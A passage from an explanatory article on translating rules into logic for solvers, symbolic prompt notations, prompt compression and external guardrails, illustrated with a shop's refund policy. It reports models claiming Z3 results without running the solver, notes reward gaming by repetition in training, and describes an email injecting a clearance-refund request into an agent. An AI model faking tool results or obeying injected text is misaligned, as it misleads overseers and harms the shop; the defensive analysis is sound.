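The solver found that Stan had caught 147. The lines can be in any order, and each corresponds to a phrase in the problem, so a person can check the translation without following the solution.

Using an early OpenAI code model, SatLM scored 69.4 per cent on arithmetic problems involving systems of equations, compared with 43.4 when the model wrote programs and 46.5 with chain of thought. On the general GSM8K problems, it roughly matched programs (71.8 against 72.7 per cent). The text of a simple arithmetic problem often suggests the order of the calculations, so a solver has little planning to take over. On ProofWriter, SatLM reached 99.7 per cent, against 80.1 for chain of thought. Ye and colleagues also found that making a model state the constraints first could improve ordinary chain of thought, so some of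 the benefit comes from the formal statement, as advocates of symbolic reasoning would expect.

Besides syntax errors, Z3 can detect problems that an ordinary interpreter misses, such as constraints that contradict each other or allow more than one answer. The system can then decline to answer instead of guessing. For instance, if the shop's clearance ban and its rule for faulty goods conflicted over order B, the assistant could pass the case to a person.

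### A valid proof of the wrong answer

Suppose the model uses "or" (∨) where the refund rule needs "and":

```
Intended:  Within30Days(x) ∧ Unopened(x) ∧ FullPrice(x) → Refund(x)
Written:   (Within30Days(x) ∨ Unopened(x)) ∧ FullPrice(x) → Refund(x)
```

Order D is unopened and full-price, but the customer bought it 90 days ago. The solver derives Refund(D) from Unopened(D), FullPrice(D) and the written rule. The proof is valid, but the shop pays a refund that its policy does not provide for. Orders A and B would not expose the mistake, because A gets a refund under both versions of the rule and B gets one under neither.

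Different mistakes in the same rule have different effects:

| Mistake | Result |
|---|---|
| A missing bracket | An error message |
| A second rule that contradicts the first | A report of a contradiction, if the solver tests for one |
| `Sealed(A)` in the facts but `Unopened(x)` in the rule | No refund for order A |
| ∨ instead of ∧ | A refund for order D |

The third mistake is easy to make because a solver treats "sealed" and "unopened" as unrelated names, even though a shopkeeper would take them to mean the same thing. Duplicate predicates like these were the main source of error when Wang, Seggoju and Paschke gave strong models a solver.

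*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists other errors of meaning, including a lost negation, a confusion of "all" with "some", and names in the wrong order. Several of these categories come from an earlier study of 604,000 faulty translations by students, so people make such mistakes too. A model that translates several statements together can also invent one or leave one out.

Researchers usually measure the two kinds of failure separately, as *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) explains. The execution rate is the share of translations that the solver can run. Execution accuracy is the share of those that produce the right answer. It is an imperfect measure of whether translations preserve the meaning, because a mistranslated rule can still give the right answer, as it does for orders A and B.

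### Choosing a notation

*Intermediate Languages Matter* compares four formal languages on seven models. In these languages, the rule that every cat is a carnivore looks roughly like this:

```
First-order logic:       ∀x (Cat(x) → Carnivore(x))
NLTK:                    all x.(Cat(x) -> Carnivore(x))
Answer set programming:  carnivore(X) :- cat(X).
Pyke:                    Cat($x, True) >>> Carnivore($x, True)
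```

First-order logic scored an average of 65.3 per cent across the models, eight prompt formats, ProntoQA and ProofWriter, compared with 60.4 for NLTK, 53.9 for answer set programming and 45.8 for Pyke. NLTK is a Python toolkit with its own syntax for first-order logic. Both first-order versions used Prover9, so any difference between them came from the syntax. On average that difference was small compared with the statistical uncertainty, but an eight-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output scored 33.2 per cent with ordinary first-order notation and only 15.8 with NLTK.

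No language was best for every model. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 6.8 per cent with answer set programming and 52.0 with first-order logic, while R1 did best with answer set programming, at 88.8 per cent. Models also made mistakes particular to each language. In Pyke, they left out line breaks. Answer set programming has one negation for "known to be false" and another for "not known to be true", the distinction that decided order C's refund, and models combined the two in ways the grammar does not allow. *Intermediate Languages Matter* suggests that the differences depend on how much of each language was in the training data, but does not test this.

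Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Selection of Symbolic Languages for Improving LLM Logical Reasoning*, had GPT-4 choose a language for each problem. The options were logic programming with Pyke, first-order logic with Prover9, and satisfiability constraints with Z3. The mixed set in the last column contains 100 problems from each dataset, and all figures are percentages of correct answers.

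| Language | ProntoQA | ProofWriter | LogicalDeduction | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic programming | 93.6 | 78.8 | 36.3 | 69.3 |
| First-order logic | 98.8 | 95.5 | 42.0 | 79.7 |
| Constraints | 80.6 | 63.8 | 90.0 | 78.7 |
| Random choice | 88.8 | 77.5 | 53.3 | 70.7 |
| GPT-4's choice | 99.8 | 96.0 | 91.3 | 96.0 |

On the mixed set, letting GPT-4 choose the language beat using first-order logic throughout by 16 points. The abstract gives this gain as 25 per cent, but that figure matches the gap over random choice. Within each dataset, GPT-4's choices beat the best single language by at most 1.3 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from telling three kinds of puzzle apart, which the prompt made easy by giving "X is to the left of Y" as a typical pattern for constraints. The experiment shows that a badly matched language lowers performance, but it is less informative about problems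 that do not fall into such distinct types.

The LogicalDeduction results help explain why notations that can express the same problem perform so differently. Only 32 per cent of the first-order translations ran, but 89 per cent of those gave the right answer. In a puzzle about five books on a shelf, for example, if each book's position is a number from 1 to 5, "the blue book is to the right of the yellow book" becomes `blue > yellow`, and arithmetic supplies the other rules of order. In first-order logic, the model may also have to state that no book is to the right of itself, that two books cannot share a place, and that if A is to the right of B and B is to the right of C, then A is to the right of C. Each extra formula is another chance for a syntax error, and leaving one out can make the answer impossible to derive.

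Some notations are also less expressive than others. *Intermediate Languages Matter* did not test Pyke or answer set programming on FOLIO, because FOLIO's problems need forms of classical logic that are practically impossible to encode in either notation.

### Solvers against models trained to reason

Logic-LM and SatLM had weak baselines, since the models of 2023 were poor at long deductions. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke repeated the comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek's reasoning model and GPT-5. In the chain-of-thought version, the model was told only to reason step by step. In the solver version, the model saw three sample translations and wrote one of its own, which the solver ran once. The model could not repair its translation or try again, and an invalid translation counted as a random guess. This design left out features of earlier systems that could have improved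 their scores independently of the solver.

On ProofWriter, ProntoQA and LogicalDeduction, all four models scored above 96 per cent with either method. Averaged over the three datasets, using the solver changed accuracy by between −0.25 and +0.63 points. The solver was slightly ahead on ProofWriter and slightly behind on LogicalDeduction, and both methods scored 100 per cent on ProntoQA. Training in step-by-step reasoning seems to have removed most of the advantage Logic-LM had with GPT-4, although these benchmarks may also have become too easy or too familiar to show a difference.

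To find harder cases, the researchers generated new problems that required up to 17 steps.

| Steps needed | Chain of thought | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3 | 96.0 |
| 3–5 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| 6–9 | 78.7 | 84.0 |
| 10–13 | 66.7 | 75.0 |
| 14–17 | 59.3 | 73.7 |

The solver's advantage appears on problems that take more than about five steps, the maximum in ProofWriter and ProntoQA, and reaches 14 points on the longest problems. It also grows with the number of rules, from two points on problems with up to six rules to almost 11 on those with 12 or more. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke had language models classify 169 of GPT-5's chain-of-thought errors. The models classified about three quarters as faulty reasoning, which a solver prevents, and 18 per cent as invented facts.

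Still, accuracy with the solver fell by 22 points between the shortest and longest problems, although a solver's logic is as sound at 17 steps as at two. Longer problems contain more to translate, so translation errors accumulate. On the longest problems, the solver version was right in 98 per cent of cases where the correct answer was "undetermined", but in only 58 per cent where it was "true" and 56 per cent where it was "false". Translations that lose information would explain this, because the solver then finds no proof either way and returns "undetermined", which is sometimes correct by accident. Chain of thought had a similar imbalance, with 94, 43 and 29 per cent respectively.

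The size of the solver's advantage is uncertain. The researchers call it an upper bound because they generated the problems from formal logic, which may make them unusually easy to translate back. But repairs and repeated attempts might have helped the solver version more.

With weaker models, the result depended on whether they could write the notation. Qwen3 32B gained on all three benchmarks, including almost ten points on LogicalDeduction. Gemma 3 27B gained eight points on ProofWriter but lost eight or nine on each of the other two. GPT-5 nano fell from 98.8 to 45.0 per cent on ProofWriter. The smallest R1-derived models produced almost no valid input, because they kept working through the problem in ordinary language instead of translating it.

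### Solver checks as a training signal

A solver can also help improve a model during training without being used when the model answers questions. Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe such a method, called SPRING, in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*. The model translates the premises, then alternates between sentences of explanation and formal steps. Z3 checks whether each formal step follows from the premises, whether it contradicts anything, and whether it is novel, meaning that it isn't a restated premise and doesn't follow from the earlier steps alone. Without the novelty check, the model could earn rewards by repeating itself.

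Reinforcement learning makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. In SPRING, the reward R combines these checks with the accuracy of the final answer:

```
base    = 0.60 × accuracy + 0.15 × parsed + 0.10 × format
process = 0.40 × novelty + 0.30 × consistency − 0.15 × contradictions

R = base + (0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy) × process
```

"Parsed" is 1 if the output is readable, and "format" is 1 if it has the required structure; otherwise each is 0. "Consistency" measures whether the steps agree with the final answer. If the translated premises contradict each other, the output earns only the base reward. A right answer in the correct form with no useful steps earns 0.85, while a wrong answer with perfect process scores earns 0.60, so accuracy counts for more than process.

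Ali and colleagues tested the method on four small open models. Qwen3 8B trained with it solved 77.9 per cent of logic-grid puzzles, compared with 70.9 per cent for the best version trained without the process reward. On AR-LSAT, the full method scored 73.9 per cent and the version without the process reward 67.3. The novelty reward mattered most for the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, which solved 54.0 per cent of the grid puzzles with it and 19.3 per cent without it. Logic-LM solved only 13 to 23 per cent of these puzzles with the same four models, so a solver may be more useful for training a small model than for answering questions on its behalf.

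Mistranslation is still a problem here, because Z3 checks the steps against the model's own translation of the premises. If the model misreads a clue, correct deductions from the misreading can still earn the process reward, and only the accuracy term counts against them. When the researchers sorted one trained model's wrong answers to grid puzzles, the largest group was the 84 that passed the solver's consistency check but did not match the correct solution.

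### Checking what a formula means

Syntax errors are easier to manage than errors of meaning, because solvers catch them and the larger models in these experiments made few of them on simple text. Solvers don't report errors of meaning, which are likely to be more common with real policies than with puzzles because real policies leave much unstated.

Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, studied this in real confidentiality agreements. One clause allows the recipient to use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. Because the agreement may not state that purpose, it does not strictly follow that the recipient may use the information only for stated purposes, though a reader might assume so. The researchers relabelled 400 examples by this strict standard, and 71 of them changed from "follows" to "undecided". Two annotators with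 training in formal reasoning agreed on 81 per cent of labels, so they also found the distinction difficult.

Five models translated the clauses into logic, with instructions to write out any assumptions. Z3's verdicts on the formulas were 5 to 21 points less accurate than the models' own. With four of the five models, Z3 was also less accurate than the same model classifying the original text without any logic. But Z3 was more cautious. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it wrongly marked 3.9 per cent of all cases as "follows", compared with 8.9 per cent when the model judged the formulas and 20.3 per cent when it classified the original text. A shop that worries more about paying unjustified refunds than about referring too many cases to staff might prefer the solver despite its lower overall accuracy.

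The prompt told the models to run the solver, Z3, but all five sometimes reported a result without running it, and these results could differ from Z3's. The paper calls this "scope laundering". A developer who wants the solver's guarantee therefore has to run it in separate software and take the result directly from there.

One way to catch errors of meaning is to have a model translate the formula back into words and compare the result with the original. However, a model that misreads a sentence when translating it into logic may make the same mistake when translating it back. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) avoids this by using a hand-built grammar of English to derive the possible logical readings of a sentence. Z3 then tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of them. If the grammar cannot analyse the sentence, or the search is incomplete, the system gives no verdict.

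When the system accepted only translations that passed this test, every answer it gave on the reasoning benchmarks was correct, though it left some questions unanswered. The test also helped models repair faulty translations. They corrected 4.8 per cent without its feedback, 22.8 per cent with it, and 62.6 per cent when they saw the closest acceptable reading. The reasoning benchmarks mostly use simple, regular sentences, so the share left unanswered could be much higher for contracts or shop policies.

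Ambiguity limits any such check. "Every student read a book" can mean that all the students read the same book or that each read a possibly different one. Clark and Katz cite an audit in which up to 48 per cent of sentences had more than one legitimate reading. Their system accepts a formula that matches any of the readings it derives, so it can reject a translation that the sentence does not support but cannot identify which reading the writer intended.

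## The view that instructions themselves should be written in symbols

Some people would avoid ambiguous sentences by writing instructions in symbols from the start. If the shop's manager writes the refund rule as a formula, nobody has to translate it later, and the manager has to decide what it means while writing it.

Suppose the manager wants to add this instruction:

> Refund orders that are recent or faulty and not on clearance.

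It has two readings, which a formula separates with brackets:

```
((Recent(x) ∨ Faulty(x)) ∧ ¬Clearance(x)) → Refund(x)
(Recent(x) ∨ (Faulty(x) ∧ ¬Clearance(x))) → Refund(x)
```

The upper formula does not grant a refund on any clearance order. The lower one does if the order is recent.

Because of cases like this, van Gassen thinks prose makes a poor specification. Prose also has many ways to ask for the same operation. An author may tell a model to convert, rewrite or map something, and these verbs differ slightly in meaning, while an arrow is the same sign every time. As a precedent, van Gassen cites a 1957 article in which Layman Allen recommended symbolic logic for drafting and interpreting legal documents. Symbols could also save money, since developers usually pay by the token and a system prompt goes to the model with every request.

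### Testing signs that models already know

Van Gassen designed a small language called MetaGlyph to test whether models can follow such signs without a legend. It keeps ordinary words for categories and actions and connects them with six mathematical signs: ∈ for membership in a category, ¬ for exclusion, ∩ for conditions that must all hold, ⇒ for if-then rules, → for turning one thing into another, and ∘ for applying operations in order.

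Eight models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, did four kinds of task: selecting items from a list, extracting risks from technical reports, applying several constraints at once, and transforming items using if-then rules. For each task, van Gassen wrote a prose prompt, a MetaGlyph prompt, and a control prompt that replaced MetaGlyph's operators with meaningless signs such as ⊙ and ⊗. There were 50 to 200 tasks per condition, depending on the model.

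The control shows whether the meaning of the signs matters or only their mathematical look. In early runs, the control prompts often produced the same output as the prose prompts because a bug had left some of the real operators in place. After van Gassen fixed the bug, the control never matched prose in any model that gave usable output. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the MetaGlyph and prose prompts produced identical output.

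| Model | Selection | Extraction | Several constraints | Transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 34 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9 | 62 | 0.7 | 0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75 | 12.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 6 | 2.5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 0 | 5.5 | 0 (incomplete) | 0 (incomplete) |

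Gemini's 75 per cent on selection and Qwen's 62 per cent on extraction are good evidence that some models can follow some unexplained symbols. Most of the other figures are close to zero, so in those cases the symbols worked hardly better than meaningless ones.

Agreement with the prose version doesn't measure correctness, though. If a model mistakenly refunds order B under both versions of the shop's rule, the outputs agree but are both wrong. If it makes the mistake only under the prose version, the outputs disagree even though the model followed the symbolic version correctly.

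Llama's outputs with symbols and with prose matched on 34 per cent of the transformation tasks, but it never followed → or ⇒ as intended, so in many of those matches both outputs were probably wrong. Kimi K2's outputs matched on only 8 per cent of the selection tasks, which is hard to reconcile with its accuracy on them of 100 per cent with symbols and 90.8 per cent with prose. Two correct answers to the same selection task should contain the same items, so if accuracy means getting the whole answer right, the outputs should have matched about 90 per cent of the time. The comparison may have counted differences in order or formatting as mismatches, or the accuracy score may have given credit for partly correct answers.

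Operator fidelity, a more direct measure, is the percentage of the time that a model treats a symbol as meaning what the author intended.

| Model | ∈ | ∩ | → | ⇒ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2 | 36.0 | 0 | 0 | 98.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.9 | 2.7 | 0 | 33.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
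| GPT-5.2 Chat | 91.3 | 21.4 | 0 | no data |

The results for ∩ matter most for rules like the shop's, which require several conditions to be true at once. Models often treated a string of conditions as a list or ignored a negation within the string. Van Gassen attributes this to the fact that ∩ joins sets in mathematical text, whereas MetaGlyph uses it to join descriptions such as "is a mammal" and "is not a bird". The logical sign for joining descriptions is ∧, which MetaGlyph leaves out. Its `∈(mammal)` is also unusual, because ∈ normally stands between a thing and a set, as in x ∈ Mammals. The case for symbols depends on models having seen them used consistently, so more conventional formulas might work better.

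The zeros for → are suspicious. One model followed ⇒ 98 per cent of the time, so it would be odd if no model could interpret a plain arrow. Perhaps no output could have satisfied the task or the scoring rule.

The GPT-5.2 results have gaps. Van Gassen ran out of credit before the model finished the transformation tasks, which explains the missing figure for ⇒. On other tasks, the model wrapped its answers in extra formatting that the scoring program could not read. Its fidelity figures therefore come only from selection tasks, including the best result for ∩, 21.4 per cent. For those tasks, van Gassen gives conflicting figures for the share of readable outputs, 99 per cent in the text and 18 per cent in a note to the results.

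### How much shorter the prompts were

Van Gassen reports that MetaGlyph cut the number of tokens by 62 to 81 per cent, depending on the task, but this counts any run of characters between spaces as one token. By that method, `∈(mammal) ∩ ¬(bird) ⇒ select` has five tokens, and "select the items that are mammals and are not birds" has ten. A real tokenizer would split the formula further. If every word, sign and bracket were one token, the formula would have 11 and the sentence would still have ten. Tokenizers vary, since some join a bracket to the neighbouring word and some break a rare sign into several tokens.

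The prose prompts were also wordy, as van Gassen acknowledges. On selection tasks they averaged 215 tokens, compared with 41 for MetaGlyph. Van Gassen summarizes one such task in eight words, "select mammals that are pets but not birds". The experiment did not test short, well-edited prose, so it is unclear how much of the reduction in tokens came from the symbols and how much from cutting unnecessary words.

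It also doesn't test scope, which is the main reason to prefer symbols. Van Gassen leaves for future work a test of whether models distinguish (A ∪ B) ∩ ¬C from A ∪ (B ∩ ¬C), where ∪ means that either condition is enough. The rule about recent or faulty orders involves the same distinction. A formula is unambiguous to a reader who knows the notation, but these results give little reason to expect that most of the eight models would interpret the brackets correctly. GPT-5.2's result for ∈ suggests that stronger models may do better.

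### Symbols in the text a model reads

Other researchers have used symbols to shorten the documents in a prompt while leaving the instructions in prose. *Telegraph English* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2026) has a model rewrite a document as short lines, with one fact per line and about 40 symbols in place of common phrases. "Heat causes expansion" becomes `HEAT→EXPANSION`. The 430 lines of instructions for this rewriting allow no more than three symbols in a row, because even GPT-4 had trouble with denser lines in earlier versions. This suggests that a system prompt written entirely in notation could cause similar trouble.

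Using a real tokenizer, Arbuzov and colleagues found that rewriting cut token counts by an average of 41.5 per cent, which their abstract rounds up to roughly 50. Some short, already dense passages got longer. Models then answered multiple-choice questions from either the original or the rewritten text. On questions about the main facts, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell only from 100 per cent with the original to 99.1 with the rewrite. The smaller GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 99.1 to 95.7 per cent on those questions, and from 93.8 to 84.3 on questions about fine details such as exact figures and conditions.

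Arbuzov and colleagues compared Telegraph English with LLMLingua-2, a program that deletes the tokens it rates as least important. With LLMLingua-2, GPT-4o-mini scored 94.6 per cent on main facts and 82.0 per cent on details, so Telegraph English had a small advantage. But the comparison was not quite even, because Telegraph English kept 58.5 per cent of the tokens on average and LLMLingua-2 kept 50 per cent.

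One of the errors shows how writing rules in symbols can lose necessary details. A legal document set a deadline of 30 calendar days after written notice, and the rewritten version was `DEADLINE=30D-AFTER-NOTICE`. The rewrite dropped the word "calendar", so the text could no longer answer a question about whether these were calendar or business days. Rules consist largely of details like this, and the shop's own 30-day limit could be shortened in the same way.

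In a follow-up paper, *Context Compression Is Not One Thing*, Bei, Arbuzov and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler version of the format on questions that require linking facts from several passages. A line in this version looks like `Barack Obama @born Honolulu | Honolulu @capital_of Hawaii`. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the passages, and a much smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, answered the questions. The score measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer.

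The symbolic version scored 4.75 points higher than the full original text on the hardest dataset, about the same on another, and 2.34 points lower on the easiest. It scored almost 12 points higher than prose summaries of the same length on the hardest dataset, with no clear difference on the other two. However, Bei and colleagues cut off the ends of the summaries to match the symbolic version's length. On the hardest dataset, the shortened summaries contained only about half as many names as the symbolic text, and a summary written to the right length might have kept more. Before the experiment, Bei and colleagues predicted that the symbolic version's advantage over the full text would grow with the number of facts a question linked together, but it didn't.

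These results are more encouraging than MetaGlyph's, probably because the task is easier. The symbols mostly mark how one name relates to another, so the model only has to look up the relationship, not apply ∩ or ⇒ to new cases.

Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, go further and abandon readability. They ask a model to compress a document for another model, using whatever mixture of languages, emoji and mathematical signs is shortest. In their main result, models kept 99.5 per cent of their accuracy on questions about a text when it was compressed to 27.9 per cent of its original length. University students who read the compressed texts answered fewer questions correctly than those who read the originals.

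The result depends heavily on which model compresses the text. On one set of long articles and stories, a DeepSeek model scored 94.4 per cent with the original texts, 90.2 with texts compressed by GPT-5.4, and 69.6 with texts compressed by Kimi. With Kimi's versions, it also wrote about five times as much reasoning before answering (2,493 tokens against 473), which offsets some of the tokens saved by compression. Larger models were not reliably better at reading the compressed text than smaller ones from the same family.

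A shop might accept unreadable text for a long delivery log, where a mistake is usually easy to trace back to the original, but it would be a strange choice for the refund policy. Symbolic instructions are meant to be rules that people can check for ambiguity, and nobody at the shop could check a rule in this form. Zhu and colleagues, who compressed documents, stored memories and messages between AI agents, warn that rewriting text this way could change a system's behavior in safety-critical uses.

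### Structured instructions for a tutor

Figueiredo's tutoring system uses three layers of structured text rather than mathematical symbols. A "boundary prompt" in plain English sets the model's role as a tutor and explains how to use the other layers. A "fuzzy schema" describes levels of understanding and the kind of help that suits each. A memory record tracks the learner's mistakes and progress. The schema and the record are in JSON, a text format made of labelled fields.

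Suppose a learner says that the moon changes shape because clouds move in front of it. The boundary prompt keeps the model in the role of a science tutor. Under the schema, the remark counts as a partial misunderstanding, which calls for moderate help. The model also adds the mistake to the memory record so that it can revisit the mistake later. The schema is named after fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, but Figueiredo notes that the schema has no formal method for calculating degrees of truth.

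Figueiredo compared the full system with versions that lacked one layer each and with a plain prompt. Llama 3.1 8B tutored simulated learners in ten scenarios for each of the five versions, for a total of 50 dialogues. GPT-4 rated every reply from 1 to 5 on five measures.

| Version | Quality of guidance | Responsiveness | Helpfulness | Symbolic strategy use | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.80 | 4.88 | 4.76 | 4.72 | 4.64 |
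| No memory record | 4.28 | 4.44 | 4.36 | 4.32 | 3.76 |
| No fuzzy schema | 4.24 | 4.40 | 4.28 | 4.00 | 3.92 |
| No boundary prompt | 4.20 | 4.08 | 4.04 | 3.72 | 3.80 |
| Plain prompt | 3.80 | 3.72 | 3.60 | 3.24 | 3.00 |

The full system scored highest on all five measures. This is some evidence that a detailed, well-organized prompt changes how a small model teaches, at least as judged by GPT-4, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of symbols. On four of the measures, scores fell most when Figueiredo removed the boundary prompt, the only layer written in ordinary prose. That layer also contains the instructions for using the other two, so removing it may have weakened them as well.

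The "symbolic strategy use" measure does not directly test the method, because its rubric gives high marks for analogies, metaphors, labelled steps and breaking a problem into parts. A tutor who compares the moon to a ball lit by a lamp would score well without using any formal notation. The schema also includes instructions to give step-by-step guidance and worked examples, so a high score shows that the model roughly followed the prompt. A prose prompt with the same instructions might have led to equally high scores, but the study does not include one. It also does not measure whether anyone learned anything. Figueiredo describes the results as preliminary and plans to use human raters.

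A companion study, *A Fuzzy Logic Prompting Framework for Large Language Models* (Figueiredo, 2025), comes closer to separating structure from prose. It tested an earlier system with only the boundary prompt and the schema, using four models and 200 tutoring scenarios generated by GPT-4. The system beat several simpler prompts, but these were weak baselines, and one was just the sentence "You are a helpful assistant."

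Figueiredo then tried each part alone. The schema without the boundary prompt scored higher on quality of guidance than either the boundary prompt without the schema or the two together. The latter result is the opposite of what one would expect from the larger tutoring system. The replies did not differ significantly in how well they suited the learner's grade or adapted from turn to turn. The schema's advantage in guidance is tentative, because the overall test for differences in guidance was also not significant at the usual level (p = 0.084).

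Even if the advantage is real, it may not come from the format. The schema contains teaching advice that the boundary prompt lacks, much of it in English phrases such as "Break down tasks, provide guided examples." The boundary prompt that Figueiredo prints also includes an instruction to consult the schema file. Unless Figueiredo changed the prompt for this comparison, the version without the schema referred the model to a file it didn't have. A fairer test would compare the same advice written as paragraphs and as JSON.

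### Glyphs and axioms

Outside research, people share prompts that use symbols much more freely. *Computational Model for Symbolic Representations* (2025), a community article on the AI platform Hugging Face, proposes that users invent their own signs, called glyphs, and give each one a rich meaning. One glyph stands for "Arboreal Nexus", a view of trees that covers their ecology, their place in mythology and the feelings they inspire. The author claims that the glyph directs the model's attention to all of these associations at once, but not that it adds new abilities, and asks readers to try to disprove the idea.

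The evidence is about a week of the author's own experiments with several well-known models, and conversations in which the author asked models whether the method was nonsense. The models' answers are weak evidence, because a model produces a description of its own workings the same way it produces any other text, and the prompt had just given it a long, favourable account of glyphs. The author recommends pasting in that account first, so any improvement could come from the explanation rather than the glyphs. One commenter replied that models understand familiar logical signs simply because they have seen them in training, and the author agreed. An easy test would be to replace each glyph with the phrase that defines it and see whether the answers get worse.

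Reusing a familiar sign may also cause confusion. *Semantic Deception* (2025) describes an experiment in which a prompt replaces the digits and the plus sign with new symbols, then asks a model to translate and solve a short addition. The hypothesis is that the task gets harder when those symbols already have other meanings. If so, an emoji or a logical operator would be a riskier choice for a new glyph than a sign with no associations.

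Some frameworks borrow the signs of formal logic without their rules. *Can enabling your ChatGPT with Symbolic Language and Reasoning Frameworks help you?*, a post by johncornell on OpenAI's community forum, recommends signs such as ∧ and ⊨ as "operators of meaning". One sample line contains `Symbol ⊨ Adaptation`. In logic, ⊨ means that whenever the statements on its left are true, so is the statement on its right. "Symbol" and "adaptation" are not statements, so the expression has no logical content, although a model may still pick up a general theme from the words. The post promises more structured and reflective reasoning but reports no tests.

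Axiom-style system prompts have a more practical aim. They state a few general principles as axioms, or they define quantities such as certainty and risk and say what should happen when one of them crosses a threshold. Their authors hope that this will keep a model consistent through long conversations or hostile rewording, but the evidence they offer usually consists of informal trials or a proposal for a future test. A version for the shop might include this line:

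```
certainty < 0.90 → refer_to_staff
```

Nothing calculates `certainty` when the line is only text in a prompt. The model may write "certainty = 0.93" because such a number fits the context. The line could still be useful if it makes the model more likely to pass doubtful cases to staff. But a sentence saying "if you are unsure, ask a member of staff" might do the same, and nobody seems to have compared the two. Testing whether such prompts are any harder to attack would also require a comparison with prose.

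### Format and the number of rules

Elaborate system prompts tend to contain many rules, and the number of rules may matter more than their format. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write a short essay while following between 10 and 160 rules. The rules were ones a program could easily check, such as words to include or avoid, the number of paragraphs and the exact closing sentence. Each set of rules appeared as plain text, prose, a table and markdown, a simple way of marking headings and bullet points. The table below shows how often, in per cent, each model followed every rule, averaged over the four formats.

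| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0 |
| Gemini Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

Part of this decline follows from arithmetic, as it does with long derivations. A model that followed each rule 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would follow all 80 in only 9 per cent of essays. The decline is still a serious problem for anyone who needs every rule followed, and no format prevented it.

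Eliav found that neither markdown nor plain text was reliably better. In four of the five models, the differences were mostly small and changed direction as the number of rules grew. Qwen 35B did better with plain text at most lengths, by almost five points with 160 rules. The largest effect was in Gemini Flash. With 40 rules, its rate of following them was 18 points lower in prose than in plain text. In many of those cases it returned only a fragment of what looked like its own rule-checking, with no essay.

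The position of the rules in the prompt mattered about as much. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 points in Claude Haiku and lowered it by 8.7 in Gemini Flash. In a second experiment, models looked up facts in very long documents, and the best format again depended on the model and the length. At about 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku found 38 per cent of the facts in plain text and more than 80 per cent in each of the other formats. At about 512,000 tokens, plain text was the best format for Claude Sonnet 5.

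Eliav did not test logical notation, so these results don't refute the case for it. The rules in the experiment were also independent of one another, and symbols should help most when conditions interact, as they do in the refund policy. But the results make it less likely that any one notation will work best for every model, and a developer who switches to symbols would need to test them again with each new model. Eliav recommends splitting sets of more than about 40 rules across several turns of the conversation, or handing some of the rules to tools or a separate validation step.

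## The view that safety rules belong outside the prompt

Eliav's advice to hand some rules to a separate validation step leads to the fourth view. Its supporters put a rule in ordinary software that checks each action before it takes effect, so how a model interprets the rule matters much less. External checks that can block a model's inputs, outputs or actions are called guardrails. The argument is strongest for actions, because an agent (a model that can operate other software) does most of its damage through them.

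A model processes a written rule along with everything else in its prompt when it chooses an action, so a persuasive email can outweigh the rule. A separate program can check the action by comparing a few values. Because the email isn't part of the program's input, the result for a given action is the same whatever the prompt contains.

In the shop, the assistant would have no direct access to money. It would have to call a function in the payment software, which might look like this:

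```
pay_refund(order):
    record = the order's entry in the shop's database
    if record.customer is not the logged-in customer:   reject
    if record.age is more than 30 days:                 reject
    if record.inspection is not "unopened":             reject
    if record.price_type is not "full price":           reject
    send the payment
```

Suppose an email leads the assistant to treat clearance orders as eligible and request a refund for order B. The function finds the clearance price in the database and rejects the request. It also rejects a refund for order C, which has no recorded price, because the last test requires a positive entry. The function also makes it easier to ban clearance refunds altogether. If every refund must pass through it, one test replaces the conditions that the logical version needed in every rule, and order B gets no refund even if it is faulty.

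The design depends on accurate records, as the inspection test shows. The database can't contain the answer until someone in the warehouse has looked at the parcel and recorded what they saw. If they record it wrongly, the function will apply the rule to false information.

### How many written rules have a control behind them

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads standing instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md. It also has built-in controls, such as a "deny" setting that blocks a named command before it runs. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files in August 2026 and asked how many of their security rules matched a control that a developer could switch on without writing code.

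A search for words such as "never" and "must" found 4,661 passages. A language model classified 870 of them as security rules and found a matching control for 16.6 per cent of those rules. Two security practitioners then checked a sample of 180 passages. After their review, the estimated share was 14.3 per cent if a control only had to target the right command, file or website, and 4.4 per cent if it had to cover the whole rule. Yan treats the lower figure as the main result.

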